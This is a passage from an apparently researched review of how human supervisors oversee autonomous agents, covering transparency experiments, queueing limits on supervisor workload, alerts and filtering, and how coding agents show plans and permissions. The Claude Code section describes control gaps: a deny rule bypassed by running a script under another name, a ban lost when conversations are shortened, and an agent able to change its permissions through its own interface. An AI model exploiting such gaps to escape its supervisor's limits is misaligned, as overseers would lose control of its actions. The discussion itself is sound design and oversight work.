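People who saw a reason accepted an average of 1.14 of the 6 wrong suggestions, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none (p = .001). They also rejected slightly more of the right suggestions, but that difference was not significant. Of the 20 people who saw no reason, six accepted every wrong suggestion and two caught them all. Of those who saw only the reason, nine caught them all and everyone caught at least one.

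This improvement was much less visible in overall scores because most suggestions were right and nearly everyone accepted those. Out of 18 decisions, people got an average of 14.1 right without a reason and 15.7 with one (p = .053).

When people also saw the report's age, they accepted 2.65 wrong suggestions, significantly more than when they saw the reason alone. Wright and colleagues call this complacency and suggest that the extra fact made the message ambiguous, which encouraged people to defer to the agent. But people who saw the report's age took about as long to accept a wrong suggestion (7.9 seconds) as to reject one (8.1 seconds). They seem to have thought about the suggestions they wrongly accepted, which doesn't fit complacency very well.

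Perhaps "1 hour" made a report look current even when a newer message from the commander had superseded it. People had to compare the two times themselves. If that was the problem, the harbour's display should make the comparison for them, for example by showing "North's fuel level is from 01:40, before the refuelling at 02:00" instead of "Fuel level: 01:40". The experiment added only one fact, the age of the evidence, and not the agent's reasoning about it, so it doesn't show that longer explanations do harm in general.

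The experiment may also exaggerate how careless people were. Its instructions said that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original. Someone who accepted an unnecessary detour was scored as wrong, but as far as they knew, they had not endangered the convoy. A supervisor who sends South to a false alarm and leaves a swimmer without a boat makes a much worse mistake.

### Showing the alternative helped as much as giving a reason

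Another 60 people completed the second experiment, in which Wright and colleagues added icons for possible dangers on the alternative route. They also expanded the agent's reasons to cover every marked event on both routes and how much weight the agent gave to each.

This time the reasons made no significant difference. People accepted an average of 1.00 wrong suggestions without reasons, 0.90 with them, and 1.50 when the message also included the age of the reports. As in the first experiment, people accepted more wrong suggestions with both the reasons and the age than with the reasons alone, but this time the difference could be due to chance.

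The most useful comparison for display designers may be between the groups that saw no reasons in the two experiments. Wrong acceptances fell from 3.25 in the first experiment to 1.00 in the second, about the same drop as the reason produced in the first experiment. The second group saw no more of the agent's reasoning but more of the situation, including a danger icon on the detour that gave them grounds to refuse it. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but they recruited both at the same university and used the same simulator and procedure.

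The extra information took time to read. People who saw no reasons took 10.8 seconds to reject a wrong suggestion in the second experiment, compared with 7.5 seconds in the first. The difference of about three seconds hardly matters on a six-minute trip to a swimmer, but it would add up if the supervisor had to check every allocation.

This is mildly encouraging for a shared queue, which mostly shows the situation. A supervisor who can see from a plain list that North is idle and close to the hull may spot a bad allocation as easily as they would with an explanation from South. But this is an inference, because the convoy experiments showed participants dangers on a map, not a list of tasks and owners.

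The benefits also varied between people. In the first experiment, people who were good at picturing rotated objects chose better routes than others, but only in the group that saw the reason alone. In the second, people with less working memory accepted more wrong suggestions, although working memory explained only about 8 per cent of the variation. A display that works for the average participant may still work poorly for some supervisors.

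The researchers reasonably excluded five people who fell asleep during the two experiments. Those people would presumably have caught fewer mistakes than anyone else, and a harbour running a night shift has to account for supervisors who fall asleep.

### Watching an agent without deciding anything

An earlier Army experiment tested only what people understood. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015), Boyce, Chen and colleagues had 45 students watch a simulated ground vehicle travel with a squad of soldiers and answer questions about it. The students couldn't accept, reject or change anything the vehicle did.

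The first group of 15 saw four icons showing the current status of the vehicle's battery, sensors, mechanical condition and communications. Each icon turned from green to yellow to red as that status got worse. The second group also saw coloured zones marking conditions that could explain the changes, such as rough terrain or enemy radio jamming. The third group saw all of this, plus the status expected at the end of the route and how certain the zones were.

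One question asked why the vehicle's resources had fallen. The status-only group's screen didn't contain the answer, so the correct response for that group was "I don't know". It scored 31 per cent, and the group with zones scored 86 per cent. Boyce and colleagues considered such questions unfair and left them out when they compared all three groups. On the four remaining questions, the groups averaged 78, 78 and 76 per cent. A statistical test of the four scores together showed a difference between the groups (p = .014), but follow-up tests did not show where it lay.

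People therefore learned from the zones why something had happened, but they didn't understand the rest of the display any better. The same would be true of many explanations in a task queue. A supervisor who reads "South is slow because of the tide" can repeat the reason when asked, but might not notice if South were slow because of a fault.

Results for trust were also mixed. On one questionnaire, given before and after the task, trust rose by about 3.5 points among people who saw the zones and fell slightly in the other two groups (p = .045 for the difference in change). Another questionnaire, given at the same times, showed no such difference. Workload didn't differ significantly between the groups.

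When the researchers asked which parts of the display had been useful, 12 of the 15 people in the third group named the current status icons, and none named the predictions. In the second group, 11 people named the zones. With more on the screen, people seem to have relied on the simplest part of it, so the extra information may have gone unused. Boyce and colleagues say that with such small groups, their results serve better as a pilot for later work.

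### How consistent the effects are

A 2022 systematic review by Van de Merwe and two colleagues found that showing people more of how an agent works had a "promising effect" on their performance, without adding to their mental workload, when they responded to its proposals or supervised it. Van de Merwe quotes this conclusion in *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (2023). It agrees with Mercado and colleagues and with Tatasciore and colleagues, who found that people used automation more accurately when they could see more of its workings.

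The evidence is promising. Most results in these experiments favour showing some reasoning, and the clearest exception comes from adding a single fact. But the studies often combine several changes as "transparency". Mercado and colleagues added the agent's reasons, Boyce and colleagues added hazards that affected the vehicle, and Wright and colleagues added the age of a report. A designer couldn't use an average across such studies to decide which of these to put on a screen. The review's findings also appeared to vary with the type of task.

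Van de Merwe, citing Endsley, lists three limits of transparency. Important information can get lost among the rest of the screen's contents, separate pieces may not fit together into one picture, and seeing more has little effect when people have no means of control. Supervisors therefore need a way to direct the agent as well as a clear display.

The findings on trust are less consistent. Trust rose along with performance in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, but in Wright and colleagues' first experiment it was lowest in the group that caught the most mistakes. Both results could reflect good judgement. Both agents were wrong about a third of the time, and people who notice such mistakes have some reason to trust an agent less. They might still rate it highly if the display makes the mistakes easy to catch. A harbour that chose its display by a trust questionnaire could pick the one that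 included the age of the report. That display scored highest for trust, but people using it missed more than twice as many errors as people shown only the agent's reason.

### Why one recommendation is not a queue

In most of these experiments, the division of work is fixed. The agent suggests something and the person accepts or rejects it. Researchers vary how much people see about the suggestion, but everyone knows who is responsible for the next step. In a shared queue, the supervisor may need to find that out.

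Mercado and colleagues came closest to testing allocation, because their two plans assigned different vehicles to a mission. But participants dealt with one mission at a time and chose between two complete plans. The harbour's supervisor also has to consider what South will leave undone if it goes to the swimmer. There may also be four other ways to divide the work that the screen doesn't show, or a task that nobody has taken.

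A task queue also doesn't flag mistakes. RoboLeader alerted participants whenever they had a decision to make, and the simulation paused from when they acknowledged the alert until they chose a route. They might have caught fewer errors if they had needed to notice them without an alert while the convoy kept moving. Under "ask first", the harbour's supervisor gets a similar prompt for each task, but the boats and the tide keep moving. Under "act and report", the supervisor gets only a new line in the queue and has to decide whether to look at it.

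The experiments also had frequent errors, with a third or more of the suggestions wrong, so participants had good reason to check each one. If a harbour agent makes one bad allocation in a hundred, the supervisor may go several shifts without seeing a mistake, and may stop reading the agent's reasons long before they would help catch one. This is consistent with the battle simulation described by Parasuraman and colleagues, in which wrong advice did more damage when the aid was usually right.

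Working agreements have had even less testing of this kind. None of these experiments gave the agent rules it could break, so they can't show whether a supervisor who can read the rules notices when a boat acts without permission. A visible agreement might even hide other mistakes. If the display marks South's trip as "permitted", the supervisor may take that to mean "correct", although the rule doesn't cover whether South has the right address for the emergency.

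The TNO and NASA studies described earlier examined how people and agents divide work or rank options, but neither reported how many bad allocations or recommendations people caught. In 2023, Van de Merwe still listed knowing whether the person or the system would perform better in a given case as an open challenge, and asked what part transparency plays in this. A supervisor has to know which would perform better to judge whether a task was assigned correctly.

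### An experiment on the queue itself

To test directly whether showing how work is divided helps supervisors catch mistakes, experimenters could keep the agents and their mistakes the same and change only the display. In a simulated harbour, every supervisor would have the same boats, messages and controls. Half would see a shared queue with the owner, order and status of each task, while the other half would see what each boat was doing on that boat's own panel. Both groups would have access to the same facts, so any difference would come from having the tasks in one list.

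The experiment could also vary whether supervisors see the working agreement. Half of the supervisors in each group would see it beside the tasks, with the rule that allowed each allocation. The other half would learn the same rules in training but not see them on the screen. Combined with the first change, this gives four versions of the display.

The boats would work under "act and report", so that nothing prompted the supervisor to check. About one allocation in twenty would be faulty, in one of four ways:

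- Both boats take the same task.
- Neither boat takes a task, because each boat's software counts it as the other's.
- The software chooses the wrong boat because it has an old fuel level.
- A boat leaves its survey without the permission it needs.

Different displays should help supervisors catch different faults. A shared queue should reveal tasks with two owners or none, and a visible agreement should reveal the boat that left without permission. Neither would necessarily reveal the old fuel level, which supervisors might catch only if the agent stated its reasons. If supervisors with the queue caught more faults of every kind, including those the queue doesn't help reveal, it might be saving them time that they then spent checking other things.

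The experimenters would record whether supervisors noticed the faults, corrected them in time, or interfered with sound allocations, as in the night-shift test described earlier. Questions about trust and preference would come last, so that they didn't draw attention to the faults.

Such an experiment would need more people than the ones so far, in which Wright and colleagues had 20 people in each group and Boyce and colleagues had 15. Suppose supervisors catch half of the faults without the queue and 70 per cent with it. If each supervisor met one fault, the experiment would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The same 186 people could also test the agreement, with about 47 using each of the four versions of the display, as long as the effect of one feature did not depend much on the other.

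A shift with 40 allocations would give each supervisor two faults. This would reduce the number of people needed, but by less than half, because someone who misses one fault is more likely to miss the other. Raising the fault rate would reduce the number further, but supervisors would soon learn to expect mistakes, and the experiment would no longer test whether they catch rare ones. Longer shifts with few faults would be better, even if some participants get too tired to pay attention.

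## How many tasks and agents can one supervisor follow?

A supervisor who would recognise a bad allocation also has to get to it in time. If ten requests are already waiting when South asks to leave its survey, a good explanation from South will hardly help. *Queueing theory*, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough idea of how long agents wait for an answer as requests increase.

### Why waits grow so quickly

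In the simplest model, requests arrive at random, each takes a random amount of time, and a single server deals with them one by one. Here the server is the supervisor. The mean time from a request's arrival to the finished decision is

mean time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

The service rate is how many decisions the supervisor could make in an hour of non-stop work, and the arrival rate is how many requests come in per hour. Suppose the harbour supervisor can make 12 decisions an hour, or one every five minutes on average.

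| Requests per hour | Share of time busy | Mean time per request | Average number of unfinished requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67% | 15 minutes | 2 |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 5 |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 11 |

Going from 8 requests an hour to 11 adds just over a third to the work but makes each request take four times as long. At 12 an hour, the queue would keep growing.

These waits occur because requests arrive at irregular intervals and some decisions take longer than others. If 11 requests an hour arrived at even intervals and each took exactly five minutes, none would have to wait. With random arrivals, the supervisor may have nothing to do for ten minutes and then get three requests at once. If requests still arrived at random but every decision took exactly five minutes, the mean time at 11 an hour would fall from 60 minutes to 32.5. This is one reason to give all requests the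 same short format, which can make decision times more uniform.

### Where people differ from the model

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, which fails when they share a cause. If fog comes in, both boats may ask for help at once, and the waits will be longer than the formula predicts. Late answers can also create new requests, for example when a boat misses the tide and needs another plan.

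The formula also assumes that the supervisor works at a constant rate. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) note that switching between vehicles takes time, because the operator has to recall what each one was doing and work out its problem. They describe the operator's work as a queue in which urgent tasks interrupt less urgent ones, so the operator may have to pick up the same task twice. A busy supervisor may instead speed up by approving requests without reading them, which the formula would count as a higher service rate. The same risk exists with today's AI agents.

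The table's averages apply only once the queue has settled, which takes a long time when the supervisor is near full capacity. A supervisor who starts an eight-hour shift with no requests waiting would therefore see shorter waits than the table gives. Some requests also need an answer within an hour, because by then the swimmer will have drowned or reached the shore.

The formula is therefore more useful as a warning against planning to keep a supervisor fully occupied than as a prediction in minutes. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that operators should spend no more than 70 per cent of their time on interactions. At that limit, the harbour supervisor would receive 8.4 requests an hour, with a mean time of about 17 minutes.

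### From requests to agents

*Fan-out* is an estimate of how many agents one person can control:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long an agent can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the supervisor then needs to restore that performance. If a boat can work alone for 20 minutes and each interaction takes 5 minutes, one supervisor can handle an estimated 20/5 + 1 = 5 boats. While one boat works alone, the supervisor has time to attend to the other four.

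But five boats would leave the supervisor no spare time. Each needs attention once every 25 minutes, so together they make 12 requests an hour, the most the supervisor can handle. Unless those requests are evenly spaced, two boats will sometimes need help at once, and one will have to wait.

Mitchell and colleagues therefore add waiting time to the interaction time in the formula, leaving out any waiting that the interaction time already includes. If boats wait an average of 5 minutes, the estimate falls to 20/10 + 1 = 3. But the wait depends on the number of boats, so designers would have to simulate or measure it before they could use the formula. Mitchell and colleagues left testing this version for later work.

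The number of agents one supervisor can follow depends on how much help the agents need. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment in which Navy personnel managed up to 12 simulated missiles, which flew themselves but could be sent to new targets. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) reports a lower limit for robots that needed more help. Sixteen people directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to collect objects from a building and get out. Participants chose destinations, corrected routes and did a visual search for each object.

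The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots left inside, and it was highest with four to six robots. People with eight robots could have matched their six-robot scores by leaving some unused, but only three did so. So a harbour can't count on supervisors to limit the number of active boats themselves.

### One operator and four aircraft

Mitchell and colleagues tested how different displays affected waiting. Twelve people, most of them Air Force officers or officer trainees, each supervised four simulated uncrewed aircraft that had to hit targets on a schedule. They did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Three people used each display.

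| Display | What it did |
|---|---|
| Table | Listed the schedule of each aircraft |
| Timeline | Showed the schedules as coloured bars, one above the other |
| Timeline with forecasts | Also marked busy periods ahead and suggested ways to relieve them |
| Timeline with automatic firing | Armed and fired weapons unless the operator cancelled within 30 seconds |

In the session with more changes, people with forecasts scored significantly lower than people with automatic firing (p = .032). The forecasts seem to have led people to rearrange the schedules of all four aircraft up to 15 minutes ahead. They kept asking for later deadlines while other aircraft needed attention, and moving one deadline often disrupted the next.

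Participants with automatic firing scored highest, but they destroyed more targets that command had told them to spare than people with either of the other timelines did. There were only eight such errors in total, and the difference between displays was not significant. With three people per display, one unusually good or bad participant could have changed any of these comparisons.

The results on waiting are more useful because they combine all twelve people. The researchers sorted each wait by whether the operator was working on the aircraft's problem, was finishing with another aircraft, or hadn't noticed that the aircraft needed help. Unnoticed problems made up 63 per cent of waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Queueing behind another aircraft made up only 5 and 11 per cent.

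So the queueing formula describes only a small part of the delay in this experiment. Quicker decisions would not have helped much if aircraft were mostly waiting for someone to look at them. But "unnoticed" also covered any wait that didn't fit the other two categories, so it may include cases where an operator knew that an aircraft needed help and left it until later.

Some operators neglected aircraft when overloaded. One gave up on an aircraft's remaining targets and kept the other aircraft mostly on plan. Another tried to keep managing all four, did badly with all of them, and did much better after giving up on one.

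People with the plain timeline or the forecasts also tended to neglect the map. They flew aircraft through marked danger zones, and some tried to fire because the timeline showed that a strike was due, although the aircraft was circling the wrong target. A shared task queue could have the same effect if a supervisor reads "South: hull, due now" and doesn't check where South is. Adding "2 km away" to that row would probably help more than a reminder to check the map.

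### Directing the supervisor's attention

Software can prompt supervisors to look at something, but responding takes time. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2013) compared three rates of replanning for a team of uncrewed vehicles. Rapid replanning could cause high workload and poorer overall performance. The human-guided planner described earlier worked better when people added searches of their own, and they presumably have less time for this if they must keep reviewing new plans.

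Performance was also worse when operators disagreed with the software about when to consider a new plan. Some ignored its prompts and replanned rapidly on their own. This doesn't show that the prompts came at the right times, because people who were already struggling may have been more likely to ignore them.

Clare's follow-up, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, examined what happens when operators can adjust the rate of prompts. Most operators did adjust it, but the starting rate influenced the rates they chose, and a high starting rate led to lower performance. Designers therefore need to choose the default carefully even if supervisors can change it.

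Software can also choose which agent the supervisor deals with next. Crandall and colleagues used data from their first study to calculate which robots people should attend to in each minute of the mission. Their model predicted that following this order would raise the average score with eight robots by nearly three points. Twelve new participants then tried three methods:

- In manual mode, they chose each robot themselves.
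- In guided mode, the software highlighted the robots it recommended, but they could choose others.
- In automatic mode, they clicked "Next" and the software chose.

Scores did not differ significantly (p = .609). Participants rated their workload lowest in automatic mode, but each interaction took about 1.6 seconds longer than in manual mode, apparently because they had to work out what was happening with a robot they hadn't chosen. Eight of the 12 participants liked guided mode best, and eight liked automatic mode least. Participants' choices matched the recommendations about 60 per cent of the time in guided mode, compared with 50 per cent when they couldn't see them.

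A small change in equipment also made the model's predicted scores inaccurate. A computer upgrade between the studies had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average visual search from 20 seconds to 15. Crandall and colleagues conclude that such models should guide operators instead of dictating to them. That seems right for the harbour, where conditions change more than they did between the studies. But the scores don't show that guidance improves performance either, though with 12 people the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

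### Two recent trials of cues and alerts

*A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Mullins and Fiore, 2025) reports a study of 28 US soldiers in two teams of 14. Each team completed ten simulated combat missions with crewed and robotic vehicles. In half of the missions, soldiers received software prompts when switching tasks or calling a play might help, and they could use a tool to reallocate tasks among themselves.

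The researchers measured *cognitive efficiency*, which is performance (how quickly the team finished) minus workload, with both put on a common scale. The score rose from −0.27 to −0.07 in one team and from −0.70 to 0.00 in the other. The second team may have gained more because its members knew each other less well, but the two teams could have differed in many other ways.

Commanders gained much less than drivers and gunners. Mullins and Fiore suggest this was because commanders still had to evaluate the software's suggestions before passing them on. Since a commander's job is the closest to a supervisor's, the overall improvement probably overstates what the harbour supervisor would gain. The trial also can't separate the effects of the cues from those of the reallocation tool, and a faster mission doesn't necessarily mean better decisions.

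NASA's trial gives clearer evidence that alerts help people notice problems. Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified drone pilots each supervise four simulated drones surveying a wildfire (*Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*). In some runs one drone's battery drained too fast, and in others worsening weather affected all four. Pilots faced both problems with and without a software assistant, which showed a risk score from 0 to 100 and recommended a play when the score reached 50.

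| Problem | Pilots who acted without the assistant | Pilots who acted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Battery draining | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Weather closing in | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

For the battery problem, eight pilots acted only when they had the assistant, and none acted only when they didn't. If the assistant made no difference, a split that one-sided would happen about once in 128 experiments. This suggests that the assistant affected objective performance, although the paper's abstract reports no significant difference.

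After each run, pilots rated their situation awareness almost the same with the assistant (27.25 on average) as without it (27.40), even though most of them missed the failing battery when they flew without the assistant. People who don't notice a problem have no reason to rate their awareness lower, so a harbour shouldn't rely on such ratings to decide whether its supervisors can handle another boat.

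The alerts in this trial were scripted and pointed to real problems. Nearly all the pilots did what the assistant recommended, so the results don't show whether they would have rejected bad advice. They might also have paid less attention if the assistant had raised several false alarms an hour.

### What to leave out, group or raise as an alert

A display can usually leave out the details of routine work until the supervisor asks for them. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment by Bolstad and Endsley in which a simplified shared display improved a team's performance, while full copies of teammates' screens reduced it and increased workload. The display should also limit forecasts to problems the supervisor can usefully act on now, since people in the four-aircraft experiment did badly when they tried to fix too much in advance.

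Supervisors should be able to see who owns each task. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, teams of three people shared a set of simulated vehicles and had to respond to 16 contacts per mission. When any member could take any task, teams sent two vehicles to the same contact nearly 17 times on average. Tools for sharing information later reduced this duplication and people's workload.

Requests with the same cause can become one item. If fog affects both boats, the supervisor needs only one question, "Bring both boats in?", with the option to answer separately for each. Each grouped decision may take longer, but grouping can still reduce the wait. Suppose grouping reduces the harbour's requests from 11 to 8 an hour, but also reduces the number of decisions the supervisor can make from 12 to 10 an hour. By the queueing formula, the mean time would still fall from 60 minutes to 30.

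An alert is worth the interruption when the supervisor has to do something, would probably miss the problem otherwise, and still has time to act. A failing battery meets all three conditions, while a completed buoy inspection meets none and can go straight to the activity log. Each alert should state the decision needed and the time left, for example "South's battery will last 12 minutes. Bring it in, or send North to tow it?"

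### Whether filtering hides the wrong tasks

However, a filter may hide the tasks that most need oversight. If the software mistook the overturned kayak in the earlier example for a "drifting object", it would give it a low priority and might then hide it. The same mistake would delay the rescue and keep the supervisor from noticing the error.

This is a good argument against letting the software's judgement of importance decide what the supervisor sees. But it doesn't mean the display should show everything equally, because a supervisor can miss a task on a crowded screen as easily as one hidden by a filter. NASA's pilots could see the battery and weather information without the assistant, and many still didn't act on it. In the four-aircraft experiment, people flew through danger zones plainly marked on the map.

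The harbour could instead filter by facts that don't depend on how the software ranks importance. A task would stay on the main screen if it had no owner, had waited longer than a set time, or came from a boat that had stopped reporting. The rest could collapse into a line such as "14 routine tasks, oldest 40 minutes", which the supervisor could open at any time.

Supervisors could also check a random sample of the hidden tasks. Suppose the filter hides 200 tasks per shift, 10 of them wrongly. A supervisor who checks 10 at random has a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake in a shift, and a 93 per cent chance over five shifts. These checks should reveal a filter that keeps making the same mistake, but probably not in time to help the person in the kayak. To protect against that, the harbour would have to exempt some messages from the filter, including any that mention a person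 or a craft that might carry one.

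## How do today's AI agents show their plans, task lists and permissions?

AI agents that work on computers have displays much like those in naval and aviation control stations, though the displays go by different names. *Coding agents* write and run software, and *computer-use agents* operate web browsers and other programs. In both, a large language model chooses each action based on the request and the results so far.

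Suppose the harbour asks a coding agent to add the missing "unassigned" column to its task queue. The agent might plan to read the display's code, add the column, test it, and install the new version on the live system. The supervisor needs to know which step the agent has reached and whether it may install the new version without asking.

| What the supervisor sees | Closest device | Who writes it | What the software enforces |
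|---|---|---|---|
| To-do list | Task queue for one job | The model | Nothing |
| Plan for approval | Task queue for one job, with permission to start | The model, with the supervisor's edits | Usually the wait for approval |
| List of sessions | Task queue across several jobs | The surrounding software | Nothing |
| Permission rules | Working agreement | The supervisor or their organisation | The rules, when they match an action |
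| Instruction file | Working agreement | The supervisor or their organisation | Nothing by itself |

None of these is a priority ranking. The agent tests the column before installing it because installation depends on the test, not because testing matters more. If a second agent is repairing the harbour's radio log, neither agent's list shows which job should come first. A ranking that supervisors and agents can both edit doesn't seem to be a standard feature of current products.

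### To-do lists and plans

Many coding agents write a to-do list at the start of a long job and tick off each item as they finish it. The supervisor can then see how far the agent says it has got. But the model writes both the list and the ticks, so a tick beside "test the column" records the model's claim, not the test result.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can present a plan for approval before it starts work. In *plan mode*, it reads files and explores but doesn't change the source code. Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes* lists the supervisor's options once the plan is ready. They can approve it and let the agent work mostly without prompts, approve it and review each edit, or send it back with comments. They can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it.

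Approving the plan therefore also decides how much freedom the agent has while carrying it out. A supervisor who likes the plan for the new column might choose the first option without much thought about that freedom. Shift+Tab adds to the risk because it normally switches between permission modes, but at the approval prompt it approves the plan.

Research systems give the supervisor more control over who does each step. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft prototype in which a lead agent divides a job among agents for browsing, coding and handling files. Each step in the plan has a title, details and the name of the agent that will do it. The user can edit the steps, and nothing starts until they accept the plan. A bar then shows how many steps are complete. The lead agent can also hand a step to the user, such as solving a CAPTCHA.

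Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built *Cocoa*, a similar system for scientists that works inside a document editor. Each step of the plan has a switch that assigns it to the person or the agent, and a symbol that shows whether it is waiting, running, finished or in need of input. When the agent reaches a step assigned to the person, it stops and the software highlights the step in orange.

This is close to the harbour's shared queue, because every step has an owner, a place in the order and a status, and the person can change any of them. The main difference is that a Cocoa plan covers one question in one document, so it can't show when two plans need the same person on the same afternoon.

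### Several agents at once

Magentic-UI can run several jobs at the same time. A panel lists the sessions and uses a red dot to mark those that need the user. Mozannar and colleagues tried this with 12 people, who each supervised three jobs at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium.

Five people said that the dot clearly showed when a job needed input, though two found its design confusing. Two had trouble working out what an agent had done while they were looking elsewhere, and two suggested adding a summary of each job's status. If three sessions are waiting, the dot doesn't show which is the most urgent.

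Approving every command also limits how many agents one person can run. Vorwerck argues in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, that such reviews become the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. The queueing model supports this. The harbour supervisor can make 12 decisions an hour, so three coding agents that each send four requests an hour would already be too many.

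A Claude Code agent can also hand a task to another agent, called a *subagent*. Software can check the task description, each action the subagent takes, and its final report. If the software finds a problem with the report, the first agent still receives it, with a warning at the top. That agent decides what to do about the warning, unless the supervisor has seen it too.

### Which limits the software enforces

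Suppose the harbour doesn't want the coding agent to touch the live queue during a shift. It could write this in an *instruction file*, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, which holds standing instructions for the agent. The agent will usually follow an instruction it has read, but the file by itself doesn't prevent the agent from breaking it.

The supervisor could instead type "don't install anything until the shift ends" during the session. The effect depends on the permission mode. In *auto mode*, a second model called a *classifier* reviews most actions that could do harm and blocks those it judges dangerous or outside the request. The classifier reads the supervisor's messages and the CLAUDE.md file, so it should block an early installation. The ban stays in place until the supervisor lifts it in a later message, even if the agent judges that the shift has ended.

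This protection can disappear during a long job because Claude Code shortens long conversations to fit within the model's limits. If that removes the supervisor's message, the classifier can no longer apply it. Anthropic recommends a *deny rule* for anything that needs a hard guarantee. A deny rule names a tool or command that the software refuses in every mode, even the one that skips permission prompts.

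Deny rules have gaps too, because they match a command as the agent writes it. If a rule forbids a command called "install", the agent might run a script that does the same thing under another name. The harbour could close this gap with a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what any command can reach. An agent with no connection to the live system and no password for it can't install anything there, whatever it has read or decided.

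Most of Claude Code's modes have a rough equivalent in the harbour's working agreement. Manual mode, which requires approval for most edits and commands, matches "ask first". Auto mode is closer to "act and report", except that the classifier can block an action. The supervisor can see recently blocked actions in a list and approve one there. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to requiring approval.

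Some settings have misleading names, however. In "don't ask" mode, which may sound permissive, the software refuses every action that would normally need a prompt. Developers who build on Claude Code can mark a tool "always ask", but according to Anthropic, in auto mode and two other modes the software can approve such a tool before the request reaches the developer's own approval step. Similarly, "human approval" in the naval design pattern could mean that nobody had objected before a timer ran out.

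In plan mode, the software normally blocks changes to the code until the supervisor approves the plan. The exception is terminal sessions where the supervisor has made it possible to bypass permissions. In those sessions, the model is told to plan first, but the software doesn't enforce it.

Claude Code also limits who may change the rules. Administrators can turn off auto mode for a whole organisation. A project's settings file can't turn it on, presumably so that a downloaded project can't loosen the rules on a user's computer. The classifier blocks the agent from typing into its own interface, because the agent could change its permissions that way.

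### What people do with an editable plan

Feng and colleagues tested Cocoa with 16 researchers. Each used Cocoa for one question from their own work and an ordinary chat interface with the same underlying agent for another. Participants found Cocoa easier to steer (a median of 4 out of 5, against 3 for chat, p = .005). Ratings for ease of use and usefulness didn't differ significantly.

Of 86 steps, people edited 28 and changed the owner of 15. They gave most of the work to the agent, including steps Cocoa had assigned to them. Some were curious to see what the agent would do, and others felt the session was too short to do the steps themselves.

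Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa for a week on real projects and kept more steps for themselves, often ones that involved reading papers closely, making strategic decisions or working out a project's main idea. Short experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how people divide work once they know an agent and care about the result, although seven volunteers are too few to confirm this.

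In the first study, participants spent 34 per cent of the session looking over the agent's output when they used Cocoa and 54 per cent when they used chat. Feng and colleagues see this as a move from passive reading to active steering, but it could also mean that people checked less. We can't tell, because the study didn't count how many of the agent's errors they caught.

Some participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study noticed faults and left them uncorrected. One realised that the agent was looking for aquarium prices on an unofficial website but trusted it anyway. Another saw that it had found only five of six recipes and thought that was probably good enough. Both decisions are reasonable when little is at stake, but an experimenter who counts only corrections will underestimate how much people noticed.

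A separate test of Magentic-UI used another language model in place of a human user and gave it notes on how to solve each task. On 162 difficult questions, the system completed 30.3 per cent alone and 51.9 per cent with the simulated user. The simulated user supplied the final answer itself in 18 per cent of tasks, so some of the gain may have come from those answers. The test suggests that an agent does better when it can ask someone who knows the task, which is different from a supervisor spotting an error that the agent hasn't noticed.

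### When a plausible plan fails

The best evidence on whether people can judge an agent's plan comes from *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025). In this study, 248 people worked on six simulated everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model. Three of the agent's six plans had faults. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct the agent while it worked, do both, or do neither.

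The table shows the results for the 63 people who could do neither. The trust figures are derived from the study's scores for *calibrated trust*, which measure how often people trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
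| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86 per cent of people trusted a flawed plan and 87 per cent trusted a sound one, so their trust was almost no guide to a plan's quality. The comparison isn't perfect, because all the flawed plans were for tasks that people had rated as riskier, but greater risk should have made them more careful.

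The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it left one out. Both transactions were in the text, so a reader would have had to know how the agent worked to see the problem. The harbour's plan could have a similar fault if "test and install the new column" were a single step.

The trip to Japan failed for a different reason. The plan was sound, but while carrying it out the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The mistake came after the planning stage, so nobody could have caught it by reading the plan.

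The measure used by He and colleagues is also a little unfair to the participants. It counts trust in any imperfect plan as misplaced, but the credit card plan still worked 78 per cent of the time, so it was reasonable to expect it to succeed.

Letting people edit the plans didn't solve the problem. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Some repaired the currency plan, which raised its success rate from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent. But people also damaged sound plans, and average plan quality fell slightly. The alarm task succeeded 89 to 95 per cent of the time with the original plan and 75 to 82 per cent when people could edit it.

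Correcting the agent while it worked helped most with the trip to Japan, where success rose from 6 per cent or less to 22 or 23 per cent. Across all six tasks, though, neither form of involvement reliably improved the results, and both made the work more demanding. Newer models would make fewer of these mistakes, but those that remain may be just as hard to see in a well-written plan.

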